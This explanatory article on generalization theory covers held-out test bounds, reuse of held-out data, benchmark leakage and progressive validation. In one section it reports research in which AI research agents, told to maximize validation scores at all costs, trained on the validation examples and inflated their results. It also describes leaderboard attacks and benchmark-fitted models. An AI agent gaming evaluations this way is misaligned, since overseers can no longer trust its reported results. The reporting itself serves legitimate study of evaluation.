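# What generalization theory can guarantee in practice: expected risk, the gap for a given training set, and the gap as data grow

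## What are the guarantees, and how do they differ?

Generalization theory is the part of machine learning research that proves mathematical statements about how well a trained model will perform on data it has not seen. It belongs to statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s along with the support vector machine, a pattern-recognition method. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that the motive was partly philosophical, because researchers wanted to know what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from empirical data. There is also a practical motive. A developer can count a model's mistakes on the examples at hand, but users will bring other examples, and a model that has merely memorized its training data can fail on those even if it made no mistakes in training.

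### The terms

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, with the two animals equally common. The developer collects a training set S of *n* correctly labeled photographs, and a learning method adjusts a neural network until it labels them well. A loss function scores each answer. The simplest one gives 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

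The training risk, also known as the empirical risk, is the average loss on the *n* training photographs. The expected risk (other names are population risk and true risk) is the average loss over the whole distribution that the photographs come from. For a function f that assigns labels to photographs:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of the losses of f on the n examples in S

R(f) = the expected loss of f on a new example from the distribution

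We can compute R_S(f) from the training set, but we can't compute R(f) because we don't know the distribution. The generalization gap is the difference R(f) − R_S(f). Many authors call this difference the "generalization error", a phrase that others use for the expected risk itself.

A model class is the set of functions a learning method could output. For a network of fixed design, it contains one function for every setting of the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. A network with ten million weights trained on 10,000 photographs is overparameterized, meaning it has far more weights than training examples. As a result, many settings of the weights fit the training set equally well but give different answers on new photographs.

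Most of the theory also assumes that the examples are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The distribution can otherwise take any form, and can include wrong labels, but i.i.d. is still a strong assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe for a large collection of digits handwritten by many different people, but badly wrong for drug discovery. Chemists choose by hand which few compounds to test, so the labeled compounds do not represent the rest. In the running example, fifty photographs of the same cat on the same sofa would also violate the assumption.

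### The list of practical roles

*Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, October 2017) lists the roles that a theory of generalization might play for practitioners. It responds to experiments in which large networks fitted random labels perfectly, although the same kind of network did well on new data when trained on real labels. Many readers found this paradoxical, but Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed it to a difference between the questions that theorists and practitioners ask. Theorists usually reason about an unspecified distribution and a randomly drawn data set, so their theorems have to cover a very large collection of cases and are naturally pessimistic about some of them. A practitioner has one fixed data set from one source. The paper recommends distinguishing the roles that theory can play and then strengthening it in each.

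Generalization theory has four roles. It can guarantee the expected risk, guarantee that the generalization gap is small for a given training set, or guarantee that the gap approaches zero as the number of examples grows with the model class fixed. It can also provide insight that guides the search over model classes, which can be useful without guaranteeing a specific value. The three guarantees are claims that can be stated exactly.

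An expected-risk guarantee is a number B, computed from data, such that

P[ R(f) ≤ B ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small probability of failure chosen in advance, say 0.05. The probability runs over the random draw of the data used to compute B. If the developer uses photographs that the network has never met, the network stays fixed and only those photographs vary from draw to draw. The training risk does not appear in the formula, and neither does the model class. Someone who bought the network from a stranger and has no idea how it came about could still obtain a guarantee of this kind.

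A fixed-sample gap bound is a number ε(S), computed from one training set and the model f_S that came out of it, such that

P[ R(f_S) − R_S(f_S) ≤ ε(S) ] ≥ 1 − δ

The size *n* stays fixed, but the training set varies from draw to draw, and the model varies with it, since training on different photographs produces a different network. The model's dependence on the training set makes the problem hard. If a function is chosen without looking at S, the law of large numbers implies that its average loss on S will be near its expected loss when *n* is large. The law doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because the network was chosen for doing well on S.

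This formula is slightly awkward for its role, which concerns one given training set. Once S and f_S exist, the gap is a single definite number. Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that it depends only on the distribution, the data set and the function, not on the model class or the learning method's behavior on other data sets. But the distribution is unknown, so a computable bound has to account for other possible data sets through the probability. Their paper also derives an exact formula for the gap of certain networks, which holds for every individual data set without a probability statement. Because its terms include averages over the unknown distribution, this formula can help explain a gap, but a developer cannot evaluate it from the training set alone.

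Gap convergence is a statement about a limit. For every ε > 0,

P[ |R(f_S) − R_S(f_S)| > ε ] → 0 as n → ∞

A guarantee about the gap as data grow holds the model class, the learning method and the distribution fixed while the number of training examples, *n*, increases without limit. It allows a gap of any size at *n* = 10,000. Some convergence proofs also give a rate, and a rate with known constants can be evaluated at a particular *n*, but the result may still be useless. Suppose a theorem limits the gap to √(d/n), where *d* measures the flexibility of the model class and equals one million. This limit goes to zero as *n* grows, but at 10,000 photographs it is 1,000 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100. It falls to 5 points only at 400 million photographs.

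### Cases that separate them

These guarantees are easy to confuse because a good model trained on plenty of data may satisfy all of them. Some small examples show how much they can differ.

| Classifier | Training risk | Expected risk | Gap | Gap as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | about 50% | 50% | about 0 | goes to 0 |
| Memorizes coin-flip labels | 0% | 50% | 50 points | stays at 50 points |
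| Network that fits its training set | 0% | 5% | 5 points | not settled by these figures |

The program that always answers "cat" is wrong about every dog, so its expected risk is 50%. On 10,000 random photographs, its training risk will typically be within half a percentage point of that. The gap is tiny for almost any training set of that size, and it converges to zero as the number of photographs grows. Both kinds of gap guarantee are therefore available for a worthless classifier. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a fixed classifier as generalizing perfectly while fitting neither the training data nor the test data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define good generalization as a small difference between training risk and expected risk, and they warn that a classifier can generalize well in this sense and still have a large error. In everyday speech, "generalizes well"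 instead means "works on new data".

If every label is instead the result of a coin flip, and the program stores each training photograph with its label, its training risk is zero. It can only guess the label of a new photograph, because that label is another coin flip, so its expected risk is 50% and the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is the same whether the program trains on a hundred photographs or a hundred million.

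Hardt and Recht (2021) show in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a standard network can be made to behave this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With fully random training labels, the training loss still fell to zero, so the success of training did not reveal that the network failed on test images. Its test error rose to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes (with two classes, it would be 50%). When only some of the labels were random, the test error rose smoothly with their share.

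The same failure can occur without random labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf take points spread evenly between 0 and 1, labeled −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there up. Their classifier recalls the label of any training point and answers +1 everywhere else. It makes no training errors but gets half of all new points wrong. The learning method is entirely at fault here, since comparing each point with 0.5 would classify every point correctly.

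They also analyze a method that people use in practice, which gives each new point the label of its nearest training point. In their example the right answer is +1 everywhere, but each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The method errs when exactly one of the two labels, the new point's or its neighbor's, is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The training risk is zero because every training point is its own nearest neighbor. The gap therefore stays at about 18 percentage points however large the training set becomes. An expected-risk guarantee of, say, 20% could be valid for this classifier even though gap convergence fails.

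The network in the last row of the table is closest to current practice. It makes no mistakes on its training photographs and is wrong on 5% of new ones, so its gap equals its expected risk. This is usual for an overparameterized network trained until it fits its data. The training risk is then zero whether the network is excellent or has memorized noise, so a bound on the expected risk depends entirely on the bound on the gap.

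### From a gap to a risk, and back

The definition of the gap can be rearranged as

R(f) = R_S(f) + gap

Hardt and Recht call this identity tautological, yet important. It turns a gap bound into an expected-risk guarantee. If a network has a training risk of 2%, and a bound with δ = 0.05 limits its gap to 4 points, then its expected risk is at most 6%, at the same confidence level. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written about systems that need formal approval before use, uses the same step to infer a small risk on new data from a small training risk and a bound on the gap. It adds that most historical bounds are too large for this at practical sample sizes.

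The inference requires both the training risk and a bound on the gap. A gap bound of 4 points means little without the training risk, since the "cat" program would satisfy it as well.

An expected-risk guarantee, however, does not need a gap bound. The developer can keep some photographs out of training and test the finished network on them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) treats bounds on the expected risk and bounds on the gap as two alternative forms of guarantee. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that bounds derived for a whole model class are almost always looser than the bound on expected risk obtained from held-out data.

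Subtracting the training risk from a bound on the expected risk also bounds the gap for a given training set. If a test on held-out photographs certifies a risk of at most 6% and the training risk is 2%, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. This bound is valid, but many theorists wanted a reason to expect a small gap before anyone tests the model. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the difference as one of timing, since a test set certifies a classifier after the fact, whereas the aim of learning theory is to establish in advance that a given number of examples will be enough. Subtraction also gives no information about gap convergence, because it concerns one network at one value of *n*.

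A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. For telling cats from dogs, a bound on expected risk is vacuous at 50% or more, and with ten equally common classes the threshold is 90%. A bound on the gap has to be added to the training risk before it can be judged. In the cat and dog example, a gap bound of 45 percentage points is barely informative for a network with no training errors. It is vacuous for a network with a training risk of 10%, because it only limits the expected risk to 55%.

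A bound is tight if it is close to the true value it limits. For a network whose expected risk is 5%, a guarantee of 6% is tight, and a guarantee of 30% is loose but not vacuous. A tight bound doesn't imply a good model, since 49% is a tight bound for a network that errs 48% of the time. Theorists also call a bound tight if no smaller bound holds for all the distributions it covers. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that this kind of tightness usually rests on a worst-case distribution. The bound can still be far from the true value for a particular data set.

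### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

The number 1 − δ is the confidence level, and δ is the largest share of possible data draws on which the bound may fail. If 1,000 laboratories each collect their own photographs from the same source, train a network, and compute a bound with δ = 0.05, then on average no more than 50 of the bounds will be false. The failures occur when a training set is, by chance, very misleading. No guarantee based on random data can exclude such sets, though they become rarer as *n* grows.

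Once a single laboratory has drawn its data, the data are no longer random, and its bound is either true or false. The 95% describes the procedure before the draw, so it does not imply that this particular bound is true with probability 95%.

Confidence intervals raise the same problem. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. An expected-risk guarantee is a one-sided version, with a range from zero to B. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for treating the procedure's success rate as the probability that one observed interval is right. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to the particular sample already drawn, and replied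 that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

Morey and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately silly example. A procedure draws two numbers from a continuous distribution with an unknown mean. If the first is larger, it reports the interval containing all numbers; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of all samples produce an interval that contains the mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean. A generalization bound can have the same problem. Suppose a procedure uses some irrelevant feature of the photographs to pick out a twentieth of all possible data draws. It reports an upper bound of 0% on expected risk for those draws and 100% for the rest. This procedure is valid at the 95% level for every network, but if it reports 0% for a network that has just mislabeled a dog, nobody should believe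 that bound.

The difference between before and after seeing the data also matters for serious bounds, though they are not built like that. Suppose a network labels 100 new photographs without a mistake. A network with an expected risk of 3% or more would do this less than 5% of the time, so the developer can report a risk below 3% at the 95% confidence level. The probability that this report is true depends on the mix of networks the developer produces. Suppose the developer produces 10,000 networks, of which 9,900 have a risk of 5% and 100 have a risk of 1%. About 59 of the worse networks and 37 of the better ones will label all 100 photographs correctly. They will all get the same report, and it will be false for about six in ten of them. If half the networks were of each kind, fewer than 2% of the reports would be false, even though the data for any one of these networks, the bound and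 the confidence level would be the same.

A Bayesian would say that the developer has to choose a workshop, because the probability that this bound is true given these data depends on a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible the various risks were before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data, and in the example it gives about 38% or about 98%, depending on the prior. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point about intervals in general. Finding a range that contains the true value with 95% probability requires assumptions beyond those already made. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection when discussing Neyman's first paper on the subject. He wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", since the desired conclusion needed the prior that the method was meant to avoid.

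Bounds in learning theory hold for every distribution, which is attractive for data such as photographs or sentences, where nobody has a credible prior for the distribution. Learning theorists knowingly accept the tradeoff that these bounds don't give a probability for the case at hand.

People who use statistics for a living often miss the distinction. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all false by the study's key. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no real difference. The test was rather strict, and other researchers have criticized it. One of its "false" statements was that we can be 95% confident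 that the mean lies in the interval, which some would accept as a loose way of speaking. But studies that used other questions also found misreadings.

Neyman saw a confidence procedure as a rule for behavior. The user acts as if each bound were true, knowing that few of the bounds will be false over many uses. This makes sense for a company that certifies hundreds of networks, provided that the photographs are i.i.d. and the company counts all its certificates. If it looks only at the networks with the best numbers, the share of false bounds among them can be far above δ, as in the workshop where six in ten clean certificates were wrong.

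## Can held-out data guarantee a trained model's expected risk?

Held-out data can guarantee a trained model's expected risk to within a margin if the examples come from the same distribution as the data of interest and had no influence on the model. The proof is a few lines long and applies to networks of any size, and the margins are small enough to be useful. The second condition is harder to meet because developers change their models after seeing test results.

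### One network and one fresh test set

Suppose the developer finishes training a network f and only then opens a test set T of *n* new labeled photographs. The test error R_T(f) is the share of them that the network gets wrong. Each photograph contributes a loss of 0 or 1, the losses are independent, and each has the expected value R(f). The danger is that the test error comes out too low by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits the probability that it is too low by *t* or more:

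P[ R(f) − R_T(f) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

To prove it, let λ be any positive number and let Xᵢ be R(f) minus the loss on photograph i. The test error is at least *t* below R(f) exactly when exp(λ × the sum of the Xᵢ) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of exp(λ × the sum of the Xᵢ) divided by exp(λnt). Since the losses are independent, that expected value is the product of the expected values of exp(λXᵢ) for the *n* photographs. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), because each Xᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

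Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *t* gives an expected-risk guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R_T(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000, twice the number of test photographs, and taking the square root gives 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A network that mislabels 5% of the 10,000 test photographs therefore has an expected risk of at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

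This argument doesn't use the number of weights, so the margin of error is the same for a network with ten weights as for one with a trillion. After training, the network is a single fixed function, and its right and wrong answers on the test are statistically like flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a network that errs half the time. Because the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, an exact calculation gives tighter limits for networks that err rarely. With 500 errors in 10,000 examples, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5.4% instead of 6.2%, and with no errors it is 0.03% instead of 1.2%. Three failures in ten thousand may still be too many where a failure is catastrophic. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many labeled examples.

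### Choosing among many candidates

Developers usually test more than one network. If a thousand programs label 100 photographs by coin flip, the best of them will typically get about 66 right. The Hoeffding bound holds for each program separately, but it doesn't carry over to a program chosen for having the highest score, because choosing that way favors lucky guesses.

The usual correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For *k* candidates, the developer allows each bound to fail with probability δ/k. All *k* bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for the winner holds too, however the developer picks it. The margin becomes √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ). Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, the price of a wide search is modest. With δ = 0.05 the margins, in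 percentage points, are:

| Test examples | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 1 billion candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 22.3 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The same correction fixes the certificates in the workshop of 10,000 networks, where most of those given to networks with no errors were wrong. A network with no errors on 100 photographs would now be certified to have a risk of at most 11.5%, instead of 3%, and with 95% probability all the certificates would be true.

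Kawaguchi and colleagues give a version of this bound in their Proposition 5. It uses a validation set, meaning held-out data for comparing candidates, with *m* examples. If F is the set of candidates and |F| their number, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ validation error + 2C ln(|F|/δ) / (3m) + √( 2γ² ln(|F|/δ) / m )

Here C limits how far a single loss can lie from its expected value, and γ² limits the average squared distance, which is the variance. The set F may depend on the training data in any way, but it must not depend on the validation data. For example, F could contain every network that reaches 99.5% training accuracy at the end of a pass through the training data, for every setting the developer might try.

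Their worked example uses 10,000 validation examples, δ = 0.1, and C = γ² = 1. For a billion candidates, ln(|F|/δ) is 23.03, and the two added terms are 0.15 and 6.79 percentage points. They total 6.94, as in the published chapter. A preprint by Kawaguchi and colleagues lists 6.94 for a trillion candidates, but the formula gives 7.94 for a trillion, so the chapter is correct.

The example's margin is also wider than it needs to be. When the loss is 0 or 1, its variance is R(f) × (1 − R(f)), which can't exceed 1/4. Replacing 1 with 1/4 cuts the margin for a billion candidates to about 3.5 points, close to the 3.4 that Hoeffding's inequality gives.

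Kawaguchi and colleagues also offer an optimistic case, in which γ² is 0.05² and the margin falls to 0.49 points. With zero-one loss, a variance that small requires every candidate's expected risk to be below about 0.25% or above 99.75%. Anyone who could justify that assumption would have little need for the bound. A binomial limit for each candidate is a safer way to exploit low error rates, because it requires no assumption about the variance. For a winner with a 5% validation error, it gives a margin of about 1.6 points even after a search among a billion candidates.

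Developers can also avoid the correction by splitting the held-out data into a validation set and a test set. They choose a network using the validation set, then evaluate only that network on the test set, so the 1.2-point margin applies.

### Looking at the test results

All of this assumes the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw the held-out results. In practice, a developer tests a network, sees the score, changes something and tests again. Kawaguchi and colleagues state that when the search depends on the validation data, their bound requires F to include every model the search could have reached, not only the ones it tested.

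Hardt and Recht show how to count the networks the developer could have produced. The error on *n* photographs can take n + 1 values, and the developer might respond to each with a different second network. The possibilities branch again after each test, so after *k* tests there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible networks. This tree includes the developer's response to every possible result, so it doesn't depend on the actual test set, and the union bound applies to every network in it. But the logarithm of the number of networks grows in proportion to *k*. For 100 rounds on 10,000 photographs, the margin is about 21 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 100 networks fixed in advance.

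Hardt and Recht discuss an attack that shows the worry is real, not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose 10,000 programs guess the labels of 10,000 test photographs at random. Someone keeps each program that scores above 50%, reverses the answers of the others, and combines them all by majority vote. The vote will be right on about 79% of the test photographs and on 50% of new ones. The best single program would score only about 52% on the test photographs. The vote scores so much higher because it combines a little information about the test labels from every program's score.

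*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a general problem of data analysis, where people propose new analyses after seeing the results of old ones. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects it to a known mistake in statistics, in which a researcher selects promising variables by looking at the data and then runs a standard significance test on the same data without accounting for the selection.

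Dwork and colleagues proposed one remedy, which places a program between the developer and the held-out data. The program compares a model's training score with its held-out score. It reports the training score unless the two differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, in which case it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The idea comes from privacy research. No single held-out example has much influence on the reported scores, so the developer learns about the distribution but very little about the particular examples.

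Answering *k* questions accurately still requires a larger test set when each question may depend on earlier answers. At a fixed accuracy, the required size grows like √k instead of log k, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026). For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14, before multiplying by constants.

A leaderboard can use a smaller test set because it only has to report the best score so far. The Ladder algorithm, which Hardt and Recht describe, reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since an error rate can fall by that margin only a limited number of times, the developer receives little information, and the required test set size again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

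### Rebuilt test sets

Theory alone couldn't settle how much damage reusing held-out data does in practice. CIFAR-10 was a good test case because so many papers report results on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) quotes a count of more than 15,000. ImageNet, a much larger collection of labeled photographs, had been the center of competition in image recognition for most of a decade.

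For a 2019 paper, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a large set of well-known models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Even the smallest of these drops is more than twice the 1.2-point margin for 10,000 examples.

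Reuse of the old test sets doesn't seem to be the main cause. If developers had fitted their models to those test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Hardt and Recht report that models with higher accuracy on the old test set also had higher accuracy on the new one, and that on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less. The more likely explanation is that the new images differed slightly from the old ones despite the matching procedure. If so, the results don't contradict any test-set bound, because the bounds applied only to the distribution that produced the old images. They didn't guarantee the same accuracy on similar photographs from a different distribution.

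Competitions on the Kaggle platform provide similar evidence. Participants see a public ranking based on one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons why ordinary reuse of held-out data does less harm than the worst case. Different models tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so a search among them covers fewer distinct possibilities than there are models. Researchers also mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, which has roughly the same effect as the Ladder algorithm. Hardt and Recht don't think these two mechanisms are the full explanation.

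Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to measure how choosing settings on the test set affects test accuracy. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, picked the best version by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracy of the two. Choosing on the test set inflated the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks. When every model's settings were chosen on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbors swapped places across the five tasks, and the top model stayed the same in each. When only one model's settings were chosen that way, it often overtook a rival whose settings were chosen on the validation set.

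This is reassuring for people who want to know which model is better. But an expected-risk guarantee concerns the score itself, and the error in the score always made the models look better than they were. Trying thirty random settings is also a mild form of search, since no choice depended on an earlier result.

### Reuse by AI research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave eight tasks to agents built on the language model Claude Opus. The agents wrote training code, trained models, read the validation scores and tried again. With ordinary instructions, validation scores stayed close to scores on a hidden set throughout.

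The experimenters also ran a version with a provable guarantee. Each agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, could submit at most 50 models, and had to stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million possible feedback records ending at the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, a union bound over these records gives a margin there of 4.7 points using Hoeffding's inequality, and up to about half that using binomial limits. On the five classification tasks, the 95% margins ran from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed differences from 0.0 to 1.9. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. The guarantee holds even though the agents repeatedly consulted the validation set, because the experimenters limited the feedback in advance and counted the possible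 records.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. Bertran and colleagues then summarized each strategy in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a new agent without access to the validation data. The new agent failed to reproduce the score in each of those 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. A short description can convey a real improvement in method, but usually not an advantage gained from particular validation examples.

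### Language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models usually report scores for many subjects, such as mathematics, translation and reasoning. Allouah and Duchi prove that this weakens the protection that leaderboards seemed to offer. If users can weight the subjects as they like, many more submissions can rank best under some weighting, and each of these reveals something about the test set. With k submissions, on the order of log k subjects are enough to bring back the full √k growth in error.

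They tested this with attacks on stored results from four public benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing language models. The attackers submitted thousands of random routers and combined the ones with promising feedback by majority vote. In one version, they saw a score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, they saw a router's score in each subject unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every subject.

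| Feedback to the attacker | Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | Attacks that ranked first only on the reused questions |
|---|---|---|
| New overall records | 4.1 points | 48.5% |
| Scores by subject | 8.4 points | 95.2% |

The figures are averages over the four benchmarks. None of the combined routers ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development, but their attacks show that the good record of image benchmarks can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

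Leaked test questions cause a more basic failure. Developers train language models on web text, and many benchmarks are on the web. Suppose a model would get 40% of new questions wrong, but it has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test questions from its training data. It will then get only 30% of the test wrong. With 10,000 questions the Hoeffding limit is 31.2%, well below the true 40%. Adding questions with the same share of leaks moves the limit closer to 30%, and so further from the true value.

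Researchers can produce such scores on purpose. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small variants of two older models, BART and T5, that were fitted to public benchmark data and reached strong scores on parts of HELM, a public leaderboard, "without meaningful generalization". Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this happens by accident, because they don't know what data a model was trained on. The article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't recover the risk that the original model would have had on unseen questions. To estimate that risk, an evaluator needs questions that were kept private or written after the training data were collected.

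Even a clean benchmark score has a margin of error. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 14,042 questions, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 1.0 point. A benchmark with 200 questions has a margin of 8.7 points, more than the difference between many competing models. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If 10,000 questions come in groups of ten about the same passage, and a model tends to get a whole group right or wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 1,000 and the margin is closer to 3.9 points. Training also adds variation. Fregonara and colleagues redrew the data and repeated the training for RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

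It can also be unclear what population a benchmark represents. Photographs from one camera are at least roughly a random sample of some population. But people write or select exam questions by hand rather than drawing them at random from the requests that users will make. The margin of error then describes how the score might have varied with other questions of the same kind, and doesn't cover the model's performance in other uses.

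### Scoring each example before training on it

Developers can't train on held-out data. Progressive validation largely avoids this problem. Examples arrive one at a time, and the current network predicts each one's label before training on it, so every example serves as both test and training data.

Let f₀ be the network at the start and fₜ the network after *t* examples. When example *t* arrives, the network fₜ₋₁ is already fixed and has never met it, so the expected loss on it is R(fₜ₋₁). The successive losses are not independent, because earlier examples shape later networks. But Hoeffding's argument only requires each loss to have the right expected value given everything that came before, and an extension known as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

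average of R(f₀), …, R(fₙ₋₁) ≤ average loss on arrival + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 1.2 points, as before, and no example is lost to training.

However, the guarantee covers the average risk of all the networks produced during training, and the developer usually wants to use the last one. Early networks are poor, so the average normally overstates the final network's risk, but the proof doesn't rule out that the last few updates made the network worse. To reduce this problem, the developer can decide in advance to count only a late stretch of training, when the network changes slowly. For the last 100,000 examples of a long run, the margin is 0.4 points. If the developer then picks one network at random from that stretch, the guarantee is exact in a sense, because the pick's expected risk is the average risk over the stretch.

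Many developers of large models already do nearly all the computation needed for progressive validation, because the training program computes the network's loss on each batch of examples before it adjusts the weights. If the program goes through the data only once, each batch is new to the network when the loss is computed, so the logged training loss is a progressive validation score. Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so for them the score takes almost no extra computation. On a second pass the score is no longer valid, because the network has already trained on every example.

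Duplicate documents invalidate this argument, and web text contains many. Words within a document depend on each other, so *n* should count documents rather than words. The usual loss for language models is based on the probability a model gave to the actual next word. This loss has no upper limit, so the formula above applies only if the loss is changed to have one. The result also concerns the training text, while users may care about something else, such as correct answers.

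### A guarantee without an explanation

Some see held-out data as the only guarantee a practitioner needs. A company can use a few thousand labeled examples to estimate how often a network will mislabel photographs, without knowing how the network works. Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that a small validation error guarantees a small risk regardless of the capacity of the model class or the stability of the learning method. Hardt and Recht think held-out data would hardly be needed if theory offered an actionable guarantee. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats a description of benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, so called because researchers justify new methods largely by beating the best previous score.

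The objection is that a held-out test only measures error. A network that recognizes the shape of a cat and one that relies on the sofa in the background can both get a bound of 6.2%, as long as the test photographs have the same sofas as the training photographs. The bound doesn't explain why training worked, and it can't be used to predict how well the next design will do or how many more examples would halve the error.

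Held-out data can guarantee a finished model's expected risk without explaining why the model generalizes, so the missing explanation is a defect only when the goal is to explain generalization. In practice, the guarantee requires enough labeled examples from a relevant distribution and care about reusing them. With only 100 labeled examples to spare, the margin is 12 points, so a developer may well want a bound that also uses the training data.

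Kawaguchi and colleagues suggest that validation is part of the explanation, since developers search through many designs and keep the ones that score well on held-out data. This explains how developers find a good network among the candidates, but not why training so often produces one. A search through a billion programs that guess at random would have an equally valid bound, but that bound would not guarantee performance better than guessing.

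## Why do bounds based on the size of the model class fail for large networks?

A test on held-out data doesn't use the training risk, although most developers have many more training examples than test examples. The oldest way to get a guarantee from the training data is to limit the number or variety of functions in the model class. For large networks, the resulting bounds can exceed 1,000%. These networks can fit almost any labels, so their model class contains functions with very large gaps between training risk and expected risk. A bound on the whole class has to allow for those functions, even if training on real data never produces them.

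### Why the training risk is too low

A trained network's training risk is usually lower than its expected risk, because part of its low training loss comes from chance features of the training sample. Training favors networks that happen to fit those features, much as picking the best of a thousand coin-flipping programs favors one that guessed well by luck. But training selects from far more candidates, and it finds one through small adjustments instead of testing each.

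Uniform convergence deals with this bias by ignoring how training made its choice. Whichever network f_S came out, it belongs to the model class F, so its gap can't exceed the largest gap in the class:

R(f_S) − R_S(f_S) ≤ the largest value of R(f) − R_S(f) over all f in F

(If an infinite class has no largest gap, theorists use the smallest number that no gap exceeds.) The right-hand side doesn't depend on the learning method. If it is small for nearly every training set, then no function in the class can do much better on the training set than on new data.

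### Counting the functions

The simplest case is a class with a finite number of functions, |F|. The class is fixed before the training data are drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply just as they do to a list of candidates tested on held-out data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The formula is the same as before, but the list of candidates is much longer. When a developer compares a thousand finished networks on a validation set, |F| = 1,000. For a bound based on the training risk, F has to include every network that training could have produced from any data, because the training data helped produce the thousand networks.

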